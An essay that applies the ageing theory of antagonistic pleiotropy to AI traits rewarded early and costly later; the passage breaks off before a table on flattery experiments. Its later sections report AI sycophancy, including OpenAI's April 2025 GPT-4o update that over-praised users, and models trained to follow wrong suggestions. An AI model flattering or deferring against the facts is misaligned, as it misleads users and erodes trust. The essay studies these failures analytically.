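# Antagonistic pleiotropy as an analogy for AI traits that are rewarded early and costly later

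## What is antagonistic pleiotropy?

In evolutionary biology, antagonistic pleiotropy means that a single gene has at least two effects, one that raises its carrier's fitness (its success in leaving descendants) and one that lowers it. Pleiotropy alone means that one gene affects several traits. Researchers who study ageing use the full term more narrowly, for a gene that helps early in life and harms later, and that spreads because natural selection acts more strongly on the young than on the old. The biologist George Williams developed the idea in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence* (1957), and it is now one of the standard explanations of why animals grow old.

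AI models may show a similar trade-off. For instance, a habit of flattering users could help a model score well in evaluations and attract customers in its first weeks, but lead those customers to lose trust in its developer a year later. The biological theory requires much more than an early benefit and a later harm, and whether the comparison explains anything depends on those requirements.

### The puzzle, and Medawar's test-tubes

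Ageing seems odd because an animal that stays vigorous for longer has more time to breed, other things being equal, so selection should lengthen life. Wear and tear doesn't explain it well. A machine wears out because it keeps the same material throughout, whereas living tissue, including bone, constantly exchanges material with its surroundings. A body that can build itself from scratch should also manage the easier job of maintaining itself. Human teeth do wear down as tools do, but Williams pointed out that we still need to explain why new ones don't grow in their place.

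In the late nineteenth century, the German biologist August Weismann made the first extended attempt to explain aging in evolutionary terms. He thought selection had produced a kind of death mechanism that removes worn-out individuals to make room for sound ones. But he assumed that old animals are worn out, which is what he was trying to explain.

The British zoologist Peter Medawar avoided this in his lecture *An Unsolved Problem of Biology* (1952, reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*) by starting with objects that do not age. Suppose a laboratory keeps 1,000 test-tubes whose glass does not weaken with time. Accidents break 10 per cent of them each month, and a steward replaces the losses. After some years the stock settles at 100 tubes in their first month, 90 in their second, 81 in their third, and so on. Old tubes are scarce only because they have been at risk of breakage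 for longer.

Medawar then imagined that the tubes reproduce at 10 per cent a month whatever their age, and that they have a hereditary defect that makes them fall to pieces at a fixed age. If the defect strikes at five years, it hardly matters, because fewer than one tube in five hundred lasts that long. About a quarter of the tubes reach one year, so a defect that strikes then is serious, but it is not disastrous because a tube has already made most of its contribution to the later population. A defect that strikes at one month is ruinous. Selection therefore barely acts against a late-acting defect, even in a population whose members do not age, provided that accidents kill some of them.

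Medawar also compared the ageless stock with one that breeds at 11 per cent a month instead of 10, but whose tubes all burst at the age of two years. He reported that the short-lived stock still outgrows the ageless one. The margin is small (counted month by month, each short-lived tube leaves about 1.01 successors, while an ageless tube leaves exactly 1), but a tenth more fertility outweighs certain death at two years. This is antagonistic pleiotropy, though Medawar did not call it that. He did not pursue the genetics, and when pleiotropy came up he told his audience that there was no time for it.

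Medawar's real-life example was Huntington's chorea, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system that most often appears between the ages of 35 and 39, when many carriers already have children. He supposed that the age of onset is itself heritable. If so, carriers who fall ill later have more children, and the onset should shift later over the generations until it nears the end of the fertile years, when selection has little further effect. He remarked that postponing a harm far enough is equivalent to getting rid of it.

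Austad and Hoffman (2018), in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?*, point to dozens of field studies that have found ageing to be rampant in the wild. Medawar had thought that wild animals almost never live long enough to decline, and that senility appears only when people keep animals as pets or in zoos. The field studies don't undermine his test-tube argument, which requires only that there be fewer old individuals than young ones. They do show that ageing harms animals in nature, so selection can act against it.

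### Williams's gene

Williams argued that selection acts on ageing, even though hardly any wild animal becomes senile. The gerontologist Alex Comfort had concluded from the rarity of senility that ageing lies outside the reach of selection, but Williams replied that this confuses ageing with its end state. A man in his thirties isn't senile, but athletic records and life tables show that he is already declining, at an age when he may well be fathering children. Selection must therefore work against ageing, and something else must favour it. Williams proposed that selection also favours ageing, through genes that have opposite effects on fitness at different ages.

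His hypothetical example was a mutation that helps the developing body deposit calcium in bone but later causes calcium to build up in the artery walls. Nearly every carrier benefits, while many die of something else before the harm appears, so the gene spreads and hardened arteries become more common.

Williams's explanation of ageing requires four conditions: a body that parents need to reproduce but do not pass on, competing versions of genes within a population, some genes that are helpful at one age and harmful at another, and a chance of reproducing that falls as adults get older. The last condition would hold even if bodies did not age, because at any death rate above zero, fewer individuals reach 31 than 30.

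He expressed this trade-off as a formula. Each effect of a gene multiplies the gene's selective value by (1 + mp), where m is the size of the effect, positive or negative, and p is the share of lifetime reproduction it affects. An effect on survival before maturity has a p of 1, because all of the individual's reproduction depends on it. An effect that begins late in life has a small p, so even a large harm reduces the gene's selective value only slightly.

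Williams argued that once the bone gene is common, selection favours other genes that keep calcium out of the arteries. These genes reduce the late harm, but the closer they come to eliminating it, the less benefit there is in reducing it further, so some hardening remains. On this view, the speed at which a species ages reflects a balance between selection for youthful vigour, which brings late harms as side effects, and selection against those harms. Ageing can also reinforce itself, because each established ageing gene lowers the odds of reproducing late in life, which makes it easier for the next one to spread.

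The evidence in 1957 was slight. Williams's best examples were two fruit fly genes, *black* and *speck*, whose mutant versions lengthen the lives of males in the laboratory but are rare in nature. He inferred that the ordinary versions must confer some advantage earlier in life, but nobody had observed one.

Williams made nine predictions. Ageing should be a general deterioration of many organs, because selection would act most strongly on whichever organ failed first, delaying its failure until it lasted about as long as the others. Breeding for longer life should reduce vigour in youth. Experimenters later tested this by allowing fruit flies to reproduce only late in life. Species with high adult death rates should age faster, a prediction that biologists still dispute. Austad and Hoffman, citing a 2017 reappraisal, say that six of the nine predictions have at least limited support.

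### How fast the force of selection falls

The force of selection at a given age is the effect on fitness of a small change at that age. Medawar and Williams described its decline mostly in words. William Hamilton, another British biologist, derived it in 1966. He took fitness to be the growth rate of a population and asked how far that rate moves when births or deaths change slightly at one age. For births, as Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007) set out in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, the answer is proportional to

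exp(−rx) × l(x)

where x is the age in question. The term l(x) is the chance that a newborn survives to age x, and it can only fall as x rises. The letter r stands for the rate at which the population grows, and exp(−rx) is a discount for lateness. In a growing population a child born ten years from now joins a larger crowd than a child born today, makes up a smaller share of it, and so counts for less. Giaimo (2021), in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, gives the full expression, which divides this product by the generation time. The division scales early and late effects alike and cannot change which of them is larger.

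A hypothetical animal population of constant size shows how large the effect can be. Each year, 80 per cent of individuals survive, whatever their age. The weight on a birth is then 0.80 at age 1 and 0.8^10, or 0.107, at age 10. Suppose a gene adds 0.1 offspring at age 1 and removes 0.5 at age 10. The carrier loses 0.4 offspring in raw births, but the gene spreads because weighting those births by the force of selection gives a net gain of 0.026.

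| Growth rate r | Weight at age 1 | Weight at age 10 | Early gain (0.1 × weight) | Late loss (0.5 × weight) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.107 | 0.0800 | 0.0537 | +0.0263 |
| 0.1 | 0.724 | 0.040 | 0.0724 | 0.0198 | +0.0526 |
| −0.1 | 0.884 | 0.292 | 0.0884 | 0.1459 | −0.0575 |

Growth of about 10 per cent a year doubles the net gain, to about +0.053. One birth at age 1 counts as much as about 7.5 births at age 10 in the steady population, and about 18 in the growing one. If the same population instead shrinks by about 10 per cent a year, late births count for more relative to early ones, and the gene's net gain becomes a net loss. The rule that selection on births weakens with age is therefore reliable only when the population is stable or growing, a condition that Giaimo states.

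The weight on survival follows a different curve. At age x, it is the sum of all discounted births after that age. It is highest from birth until the first breeding age, then falls steadily, reaching zero when reproduction ends. The effect of Williams's bone gene on childhood survival therefore counts at full weight, while the arterial harm counts at the weight for the age when it sets in. This curve falls with adult age even in a shrinking population. However, Giaimo notes that some other measures of the force of selection do not always decline, so Hamilton's belief that ageing must evolve everywhere was too strong.

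### Two neighbouring theories

Because selection weakens with age, ageing can evolve even without genes that have early benefits. New mutations keep arising, and most of those that affect fitness are harmful. If the harm comes late, selection hardly acts on it, and the mutation can become common by chance. This theory is called mutation accumulation and is usually credited to Medawar. In both theories, late harms persist because selection against them is weak, but the theories differ on why the gene became common. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, selection favoured the gene for its early benefit, which the young would lose if it were removed. Under mutation accumulation, the gene spread by chance, so removing it would not sacrifice any early benefit.

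Austad and Hoffman note that the two theories also predict different patterns across species. Mutations arise at random, so if accumulation were the main cause of ageing, each lineage should decay in its own way. If only a limited number of biological processes are useful early and damaging late, antagonistic pleiotropy should produce the same mechanisms of ageing in distantly related species. Researchers who study ageing in worms to learn about people implicitly assume that the two species share these mechanisms. Rose and colleagues stress that mutation accumulation and antagonistic pleiotropy can both occur in one species, and some fruit fly studies find signs of both.

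Thomas Kirkwood's disposable soma theory (1977) holds that resources the body uses for reproduction are not available to repair the soma, which is the body as distinct from the egg and sperm line. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2002), in *Evolutionary Theories of Aging and Longevity*, treat this as a special case of antagonistic pleiotropy. Lemaître, Moorad and colleagues (2024), in *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging*, argue that its relation to the genetic theories has never been clear enough, and place it in a hierarchy that runs from genes up to rates of survival and reproduction. A shortage of resources is one way an early gain can lead to a late loss. Williams's bone gene is an example of another, in which no resource runs short and the harm comes from calcium ending up in the wrong place.

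### What happens when experimenters change one gene

Austad and Hoffman give full weight only to experiments in which researchers alter a single gene and then observe opposite effects on fitness early and late in life. Trade-offs in wild animals do not meet this standard. Red squirrels that breed early die younger than those that wait, and western gulls show something similar, but nobody knows which genes are responsible, or whether any one gene causes both the early breeding and the earlier death.

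Most of the experiments follow Williams's account in reverse order. Researchers disable or weaken a gene, find that the animals live longer, and then look for what the animals have lost. If they have lost something early in life, the normal version of the gene provides an early benefit and causes harm later.

The best-known case is *daf-2*, a gene for an insulin-like receptor in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Mutations that weaken it double the worm's lifespan but cut reproduction by 18 to 23 per cent, and the lost offspring are early ones. When researchers put mutant and normal worms together, the mutants went extinct within four generations with constant food and within three when food came in pulses. In soil, where the species lives, a similar long-lived mutant lost its survival advantage altogether. Mutants of a related gene, *age-1*, live 65 per cent longer and compete equally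 well with normal worms while food is plentiful, but soon disappear when food is intermittent. An experimenter who had tested *age-1* mutants only with plentiful food would have reported a longer lifespan with no disadvantage.

Results in other species are similar. Among yeast strains that live longer because of a single deleted gene, 65 per cent do worse than ordinary yeast in direct competition, mainly because they grow more slowly. Fruit flies with both copies of the gene *chico* disabled live longer, but the females are sterile. Ames dwarf mice, which lack a working gene for pituitary development, live 48 to 67 per cent longer than their normal relatives but are small, sensitive to cold and sterile. In one experiment, biologists released mice with and without the gene *p66shc* into a large outdoor enclosure in western Russia. After 13 months, the number of normal mice had nearly tripled,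 while the number without the gene had fallen to a quarter of its starting level. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off with lifespan than it seems, because a follow-up could not reproduce the longer lives reported by the first laboratory to disable *p66shc*. The remaining late-life benefits are to health, such as resistance to obesity and atherosclerosis.

Breaking a gene usually does some harm, so a drop in fertility alone would not be surprising. It is more striking that the same break lengthens life, and that this happens repeatedly through the insulin pathway in animals as distantly related as worms and flies. We would expect this from Williams's theory but not from mutation accumulation. There is weaker evidence that such trade-offs are close to universal. Several long-lived fly mutants, including *indy*, show no loss of fertility. Austad and Hoffman answer that fertility is only one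 part of early fitness, and that few laboratories check how well the larvae compete, where several studies have found a disadvantage. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to rule out because the disadvantage could always be in a trait nobody measured, and many reports of long-lived mutants contain no data on early fitness.

### The argument over human evidence

Austad and Hoffman left out human studies and wrote that no compelling case was known in which researchers had identified the gene behind a human trade-off. Byars and Voskarides (2019), in *Genes that improved fitness also cost modern humans*, objected that this overlooked several recent studies. They argued that humans are particularly important because so many people now live well past their reproductive years, long enough for the late costs to appear.

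Researchers have proposed several candidates for antagonistic pleiotropy in humans. Gene regions that raise the risk of coronary heart disease also tend to be associated with having more children. The ε4 version of the gene *APOE* predisposes people to Alzheimer's disease after 60, but some studies find that young carriers do better on tests of memory, attention and verbal fluency. Another variant reduces the activity of *GDF5*, a gene for joint and bone growth. It makes people shorter, which may have helped in cold climates, but it lies in a stretch of DNA associated with arthritis in old age. Extra copies of the gene *SPATA31* appear to help cells repair damage from ultraviolet light, but long-lived people carry fewer of them.

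Austad and Hoffman (2019) replied in *Response to genes that improved fitness also cost modern humans* that these were fine studies, but they held to the standard. Nobody can alter a gene in a group of people and wait sixty years, so human results are nearly always correlations, and a single such study is "highly suggestive at best, but never compelling". They used the heart disease work as an example. It relies on signs of past selection near the disease genes and on a correlation between those genes and family size in a modern, middle-class and mostly white population. It supports Williams's theory only if the same correlation held throughout human history and if heart disease used to strike people while they were still of reproductive age. Calcified arteries in Egyptian mummies lend the second assumption some support. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who live by subsistence farming and foraging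 and stay very active, are evidence against it. Scans found enough arterial calcium to signal moderate or high risk in only 1 per cent of those aged 45 to 54 and 2 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. Williams's own hypothetical example was hardened arteries, and it is still unclear whether early humans suffered from them at all.

Both sides agree on most of the facts but dispute how much a correlation can show when the experiment is impossible. A method that falls between correlation and experiment has since supplied more evidence. In *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases* (*eLife*, 2025), Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues used Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited variants as stand-ins for an exposure, here the age at which a woman has her first period (menarche) or her first child. People inherit these variants more or less at random,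 so women with the variants for early menarche should not differ systematically from other women in income or habits, as women who actually matured early might. Xiang and colleagues discarded variants that earlier research had tied to education, smoking, alcohol and other confounders, and kept 209 for menarche and 33 for first birth.

Genetic variants for later menarche were associated with longer-lived parents, less frailty and lower odds of several diseases. The odds ratio (below 1 means lower odds) was 0.90 for late-onset Alzheimer's disease, 0.86 for breast cancer and 0.84 for early-onset chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Variants for later first birth had an odds ratio of 0.89 for type 2 diabetes. These effects are modest, and the interval for Alzheimer's, 0.81 to 0.99, only just excludes no effect. Osteoporosis showed a very slight association in the opposite direction. In total,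 158 variants influenced at least one outcome of ageing, some of them in the growth hormone and insulin-like growth factor pathways that also govern lifespan in laboratory animals. Body mass index accounts for part of the effect. Early menarche and early childbirth are both associated with higher weight, and the link to heart failure vanished once the team removed variants that affect weight, though most of the other links remained.

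The team then checked the pattern in the UK Biobank, a large health database of British volunteers. Among 179,821 women, those who had their first period before 11 and their first child before 21 had 1.9 times the odds of diabetes, 1.8 times the odds of heart failure and 4.4 times the odds of obesity, compared with women who had their first period at 13 to 14 and their first child at 26 to 30. However, women with three children were more likely to reach 80 than women with none, so not all of the data suggest that reproduction shortens life.

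The study still doesn't meet Austad and Hoffman's standard for a demonstration because nobody changed a gene, and Xiang and colleagues call for laboratory work to confirm the causes. The evidence for an early benefit is also weaker than the evidence for later harm. Xiang and colleagues treat early menarche and early childbirth as the benefit, but they didn't measure fitness, which would mean counting whether women with those variants left more descendants.

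## When does an AI trait count as a case of it?

A search in late 2026 found no work that applies antagonistic pleiotropy to AI by name, so the comparison below draws on separate sources, mainly a general statement of natural selection from 1970 and several recent papers that treat AI models as evolving populations. The comparison requires only that developers and users keep some models and drop others, partly because of the models' traits. It does not depend on the stronger argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) that competition will favour AI agents with undesirable traits, or on critical replies such as *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025).

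### Translating the terms

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in fitness. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and wrote that a population would evolve whether the resemblance came from genes or culture. Selection also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. Two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

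AI models vary. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, notes that the public repository Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, most of them modified from a few large ones. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that modern AI systems have no natural source of heritable variation, because a single model doesn't generate variants of itself, and that training a group of models towards one goal makes them more alike. The first point is true of a model left alone, but developers supply variation whenever they change the data, the reward or the instructions, and Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to come from a particular source. The second is more serious, because if every model on the market flatters its users to the same degree, there is no variation in flattery for selection to act on.

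A model can inherit a trait in at least four ways. A developer can start from an older model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The new model can learn from text that older models wrote. The developer can reuse a training recipe, including what it rewards, and so recreate the trait in a network trained from scratch. People can also copy a prompt from one AI agent to another.

Inheritance through weights can be very faithful. In one of Gilestro's experiments, small language models passed a set of add-on weights down six generations, and each generation learned a new skill. In the lines that did not have to merge with others, accuracy on the first skill rose from 85 to 88 per cent, helped by some practice examples from earlier skills. The models inherited learned skills through their weights, whereas animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Data can also carry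 a trait. Gilestro cites evidence that about 250 documents are enough to install a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes.

Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that reproduces only by copying its weight file cannot evolve, because the copies never differ. Hintze built tiny models that write out a program for training their own offspring, and these made copying errors. One error changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment that the program ignores, and all 20 of that model's offspring carried the change. When a company serves a million identical copies of a model, the model becomes more numerous, but selection can act only if another model might have been served instead.

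Reproduction is harder to translate. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats modified models or agents as the offspring, and evaluation and retention as the equivalent of reproductive success. That covers selection before release but leaves out what happens afterwards. Hintze counts only viable offspring, meaning those that can reproduce in turn, and a similar rule makes sense for commercial models. Under that rule, a model that tops a leaderboard has not reproduced if nobody adopts it or builds on it. Fitness for an AI model therefore means success in being released, adopted and used as the basis of later models. A model can succeed in one of these ways and not another, for instance when it is popular but its developer abandons the design and starts afresh.

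"Early" covers training, evaluation before release and first adoption, and "late" means after those decisions, whatever the date. A harm that appears two weeks after launch is late if the developer can no longer reverse the launch, but early if the developer is still choosing between two versions. A late harm still counts if it falls on descendants. Lewontin's later wording, from 1985, refers to offspring "either in immediate or remote generations" (quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*).

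Age also means something different for a model. An animal's body changes as it gets older, but a released model's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. Any harm that appears late must come from changes around the model, such as users noticing a habit they had missed, or from later training. For example, *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes how training a model on documents can link two behaviours without directly shifting either, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other.

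### Five tests

An AI trait is a case of antagonistic pleiotropy if it passes all of these tests:

1. The trait wins selection because of its early reward. Developers or users would be less likely to choose the model without it.
2. The trait brings a late cost, which appears after those choices.
3. One cause, such as a learned disposition or a change in training, produces both the reward and the cost.
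4. The cost reduces the bearer's own later success.
5. Selection acts weakly on the cost because it comes late.

The bearer of the trait may be a single model, a line of models that inherit from one another, or a developer. Anyone applying the analogy has to specify which one they mean and use it throughout. If a model gains users while its developer's other products lose them, the gain and the loss belong to different bearers, and the comparison with a gene holds only if both are counted for the developer.

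The requirement of one cause corresponds to Austad and Hoffman's insistence on experiments that alter a single gene. AI researchers can often meet this requirement more easily than biologists, by training two models that differ in one respect and comparing them early and late. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) ran such an experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, although they did not follow the models after training. They trained a small language model on four-option arithmetic questions, and each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10 to 90 per cent, and trained three copies of the model in each condition.

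They then gave the models questions with wrong suggestions. When suggestions had been right half the time during training, one of the three copies followed almost every wrong one, as did two of three at 75 per cent and two of three at 90 per cent. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models whose training suggestions had been right a quarter of the time or less, which is no better than random guessing. Most likely, a single disposition to follow suggestions earned reward when they were usually right and caused errors when they were wrong. That would satisfy the third test. The errors had no effect on whether anyone kept the model, so the experiment doesn't address the last two tests.

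Soubki and colleagues found that such changes obey the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes under selection:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

T is the average level of the trait across the model's answers, and s is how strongly one answer shows it. The term ω compares an answer's probability after a training step with its probability before. When training makes the answers that show the trait more likely, the covariance is positive and the trait becomes more common. The last term covers any change in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero for a trait visible in the text, because a flattering sentence is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. In the arithmetic experiment, the equation's estimates, averaged over the three copies, ended within 0.016 of the measured change.

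The equation also shows why a trait can spread without passing the first test. The covariance can be positive even if the trait does not contribute to the reward. Soubki and colleagues simulated this with a simple table of possible answers. The reward depended on each answer's hidden quality, and the trait only tended to accompany quality. The trait still became more common, although removing it would not have lowered the reward. They call such traits hitchhikers and compare them to the floppy ears that appeared in silver foxes when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred them only for tameness.

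The fifth test is whether the trait survives because its harm is delayed. If the developer would have ignored the same harm on the first day, the delay doesn't explain why the trait survived.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of replacing a released model each month. The bearer of the trait is that model, and its fitness is its adoption while it remains in service. The trait adds 4 percentage points of adoption at month 1 and removes 10 at month 12. To see whether selection favours the trait, we multiply each effect by the chance that the model is still in service, which is 0.90 at month 1 and 0.90^12, or 0.28, at month 12. This is Hamilton's weight for a population of constant size, with months in place of years.

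| Month of the cost | Weight | Weighted gain | Weighted loss | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 3.6 | 7.3 | against the trait |
| 9 | 0.39 | 3.6 | 3.9 | against the trait |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.6 | 3.5 | for the trait |
| 12 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 2.8 | for the trait |

Every row has the same trait and the same amount of harm. Selection opposes the trait if the harm comes at month 3 and favours it if the harm comes at month 12, switching between months 9 and 10. Faster replacement or a growing market would change the weights.

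The result depends heavily on the choice of bearer. Replacing a model avoids the late loss only if the loss ends with that model. If the successor inherits both the trait and the users' resentment, the bearer is the model line, and the relevant risk is that the whole line ends. If that risk is 1 per cent a month, the weight at month 12 is 0.89, the loss is 8.9 against a gain of 4.0, and selection opposes the trait. The company that keeps making such models can therefore lose a great deal from the trait even when a single model loses very little.

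### An evolving market with no late cost

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a population of 20 AI agents that meets Lewontin's conditions and watched it evolve. The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

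Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. Agents that fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace a bankrupt agent, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that survivor's prompt. At the start, the average agent lost about 210 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round.

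The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not adapt strategically. Rewriting alone might still have shifted the prompts in some direction, even without selection. To check, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no money, in which they removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

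| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy and token use both rose in the neutral condition. Neither change was statistically significant, but Claude may tend to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. Compared with the neutral condition, selection significantly raised final accuracy where errors cost money, and significantly lowered both accuracy and token use where tokens cost money. Token use was also higher than neutral where errors cost money (443 tokens compared with 383), but not significantly.

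Accuracy collapsed when agents were charged for tokens, even though accuracy itself had no price. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, and the figure was similar within each condition, including the neutral one. The link therefore comes from the model, which does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. Prompts that suppressed the steps saved money but made the answers much less accurate. One surviving prompt in the token market began "You are a silent calculator", while one from the other market included an instruction to double-check calculations. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

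Biologists call this a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another. It resembles antagonistic pleiotropy because a single instruction, to skip the working, both saved money and made the answers worse. But the token market never charged agents for errors, so the experiment cannot show whether selection against a trait is weaker when its cost comes late. A modified version could fine agents for each error ten rounds after they made it. Agents that went bankrupt before then would never pay, so careless prompts might spread despite the fines.

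### Three rival explanations

A trait can also be beneficial early and harmful later for reasons that have little to do with antagonistic pleiotropy. The harm may be one that nobody tested for, which is the AI counterpart of mutation accumulation. An organism that adapts to a new environment can lose functions it no longer uses, as *Pleiotropic consequences of adaptation across gradations of environmental stress in budding yeast* (2014) notes. Similarly, a model might get worse at a minor language while it trains on other things, and evaluations before release would miss this if none covered that language.

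A developer could tell such a fault from antagonistic pleiotropy by repairing it and repeating the early evaluations. If the scores drop, the fault came with an early reward, and if they hold, nothing had favoured it. Comparing developers also helps. Accidental faults should differ from one developer to the next, while a real trade-off should keep producing the same trait, as Austad and Hoffman argued about species. The inference is weaker for AI because developers often share data, methods and earlier models, so two chatbots with the same habit may have picked it up from a common source. Worms and flies, by contrast, have evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years.

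Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a poor guide once people optimise for it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, on training language models with human feedback, says, "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains flattery in this way. If human raters prefer answers that accept their premises, a reward model trained on their choices can learn that agreement is good, and further training then produces more agreement. This explanation doesn't require a delay, because the harm could be present in the first conversation without being reflected in the score.

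A developer can distinguish antagonistic pleiotropy from Goodhart's law by applying the same measure at two different times. For example, the developer could compare user satisfaction with two versions of a model, one with the trait and one without, in the first week and again after six months. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, the version with the trait should do better at first, but its advantage should shrink or reverse as the trait's cost starts to lower satisfaction. Under Goodhart's law, if satisfaction doesn't reflect the harm at all, that version should keep doing better however long the developer waits, and the remedy is a better measure. Both explanations can hold at once. First-week satisfaction is a proxy for lasting satisfaction, so a developer who selects on it may run into Goodhart's law because the cost comes late.

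Harm may also fall only on third parties. A model that writes persuasive spam harms strangers who never chose to use it, and its developer may lose nothing. This can look like a late harm to the model because the damage builds up slowly, but selection would ignore it even if it were immediate. Signs that selection is responding would be a fall in the model's own adoption after the harm appears, or developers becoming less willing to build on it. An article published by Human Progress argues that companies will rush to react if their chatbots do something dangerous, such as encouraging suicide. When that happens, a harm to outsiders has become a cost to the developer. Whether a trait passes the fourth test can therefore depend on publicity and liability law, and can change while the model stays the same.

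## Does flattery fit the pattern?

Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, means agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts warrant. It is an obvious candidate for antagonistic pleiotropy because users tend to like it at first, and some have later been seriously harmed. Whether it passes the five tests depends largely on whether that harm ever has consequences for the model or its developer.

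### Why training on approval produces flattery

Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval. Human raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, and if they pick the agreeable one slightly too often, the reward model trained on their choices passes that bias on to the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this bias using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), models of human preference often favoured a convincingly written answer that endorsed the misconception over an accurate one.

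Raters also decide within minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or cut off a friend may need months to find out whether the advice was good. By then the developer has already trained on the rating, which may have been high even if the person later regrets the advice.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model more flattering. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

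OpenAI then put the new version through its usual offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, and an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version while others kept the old one. The model did well on the evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than these vague concerns and released the model.

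The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

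Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, according to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called "HH" and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it was too prone to prolonging conversations and praised users extravagantly.

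HH comes close to passing the first test, which is whether the trait was selected for its early reward. Its rivals also scored well on intelligence and safety, but HH won because users liked it more and returned more often. However, the candidates were trained slightly differently, so the A/B test could not show that flattery was the reason. Flattery is still the most likely explanation, because OpenAI's teams later concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

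The fifth test, whether the trait survives because its harm is delayed, is harder for HH to pass. Vocal users complained at once, and one got the chatbot to agree that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. The harm counts as late because it came after the release decision, but OpenAI could still reverse that decision and did so within days. Selection against HH was therefore about as strong as it could be.

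The version that replaced it is a better candidate. OpenAI went back to "GG", an update from late March. GG also flattered users, and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG's flattery was milder, and tolerable enough to last for months. But if OpenAI kept GG for its coding, the flattery may have been a hitchhiker, like the traits in Soubki and colleagues' simulation that spread without contributing to the reward.

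### Do people prefer a flattering model?

Experiments that deliberately vary flattery can settle more than the A/B test could. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran a large set of them for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first gave 11 models from seven developers 11,587 prompts in which people described something they had done or were considering. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

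Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a flattering or a critical model over eight turns. The table compares people who got flattering responses with those who got critical ones.

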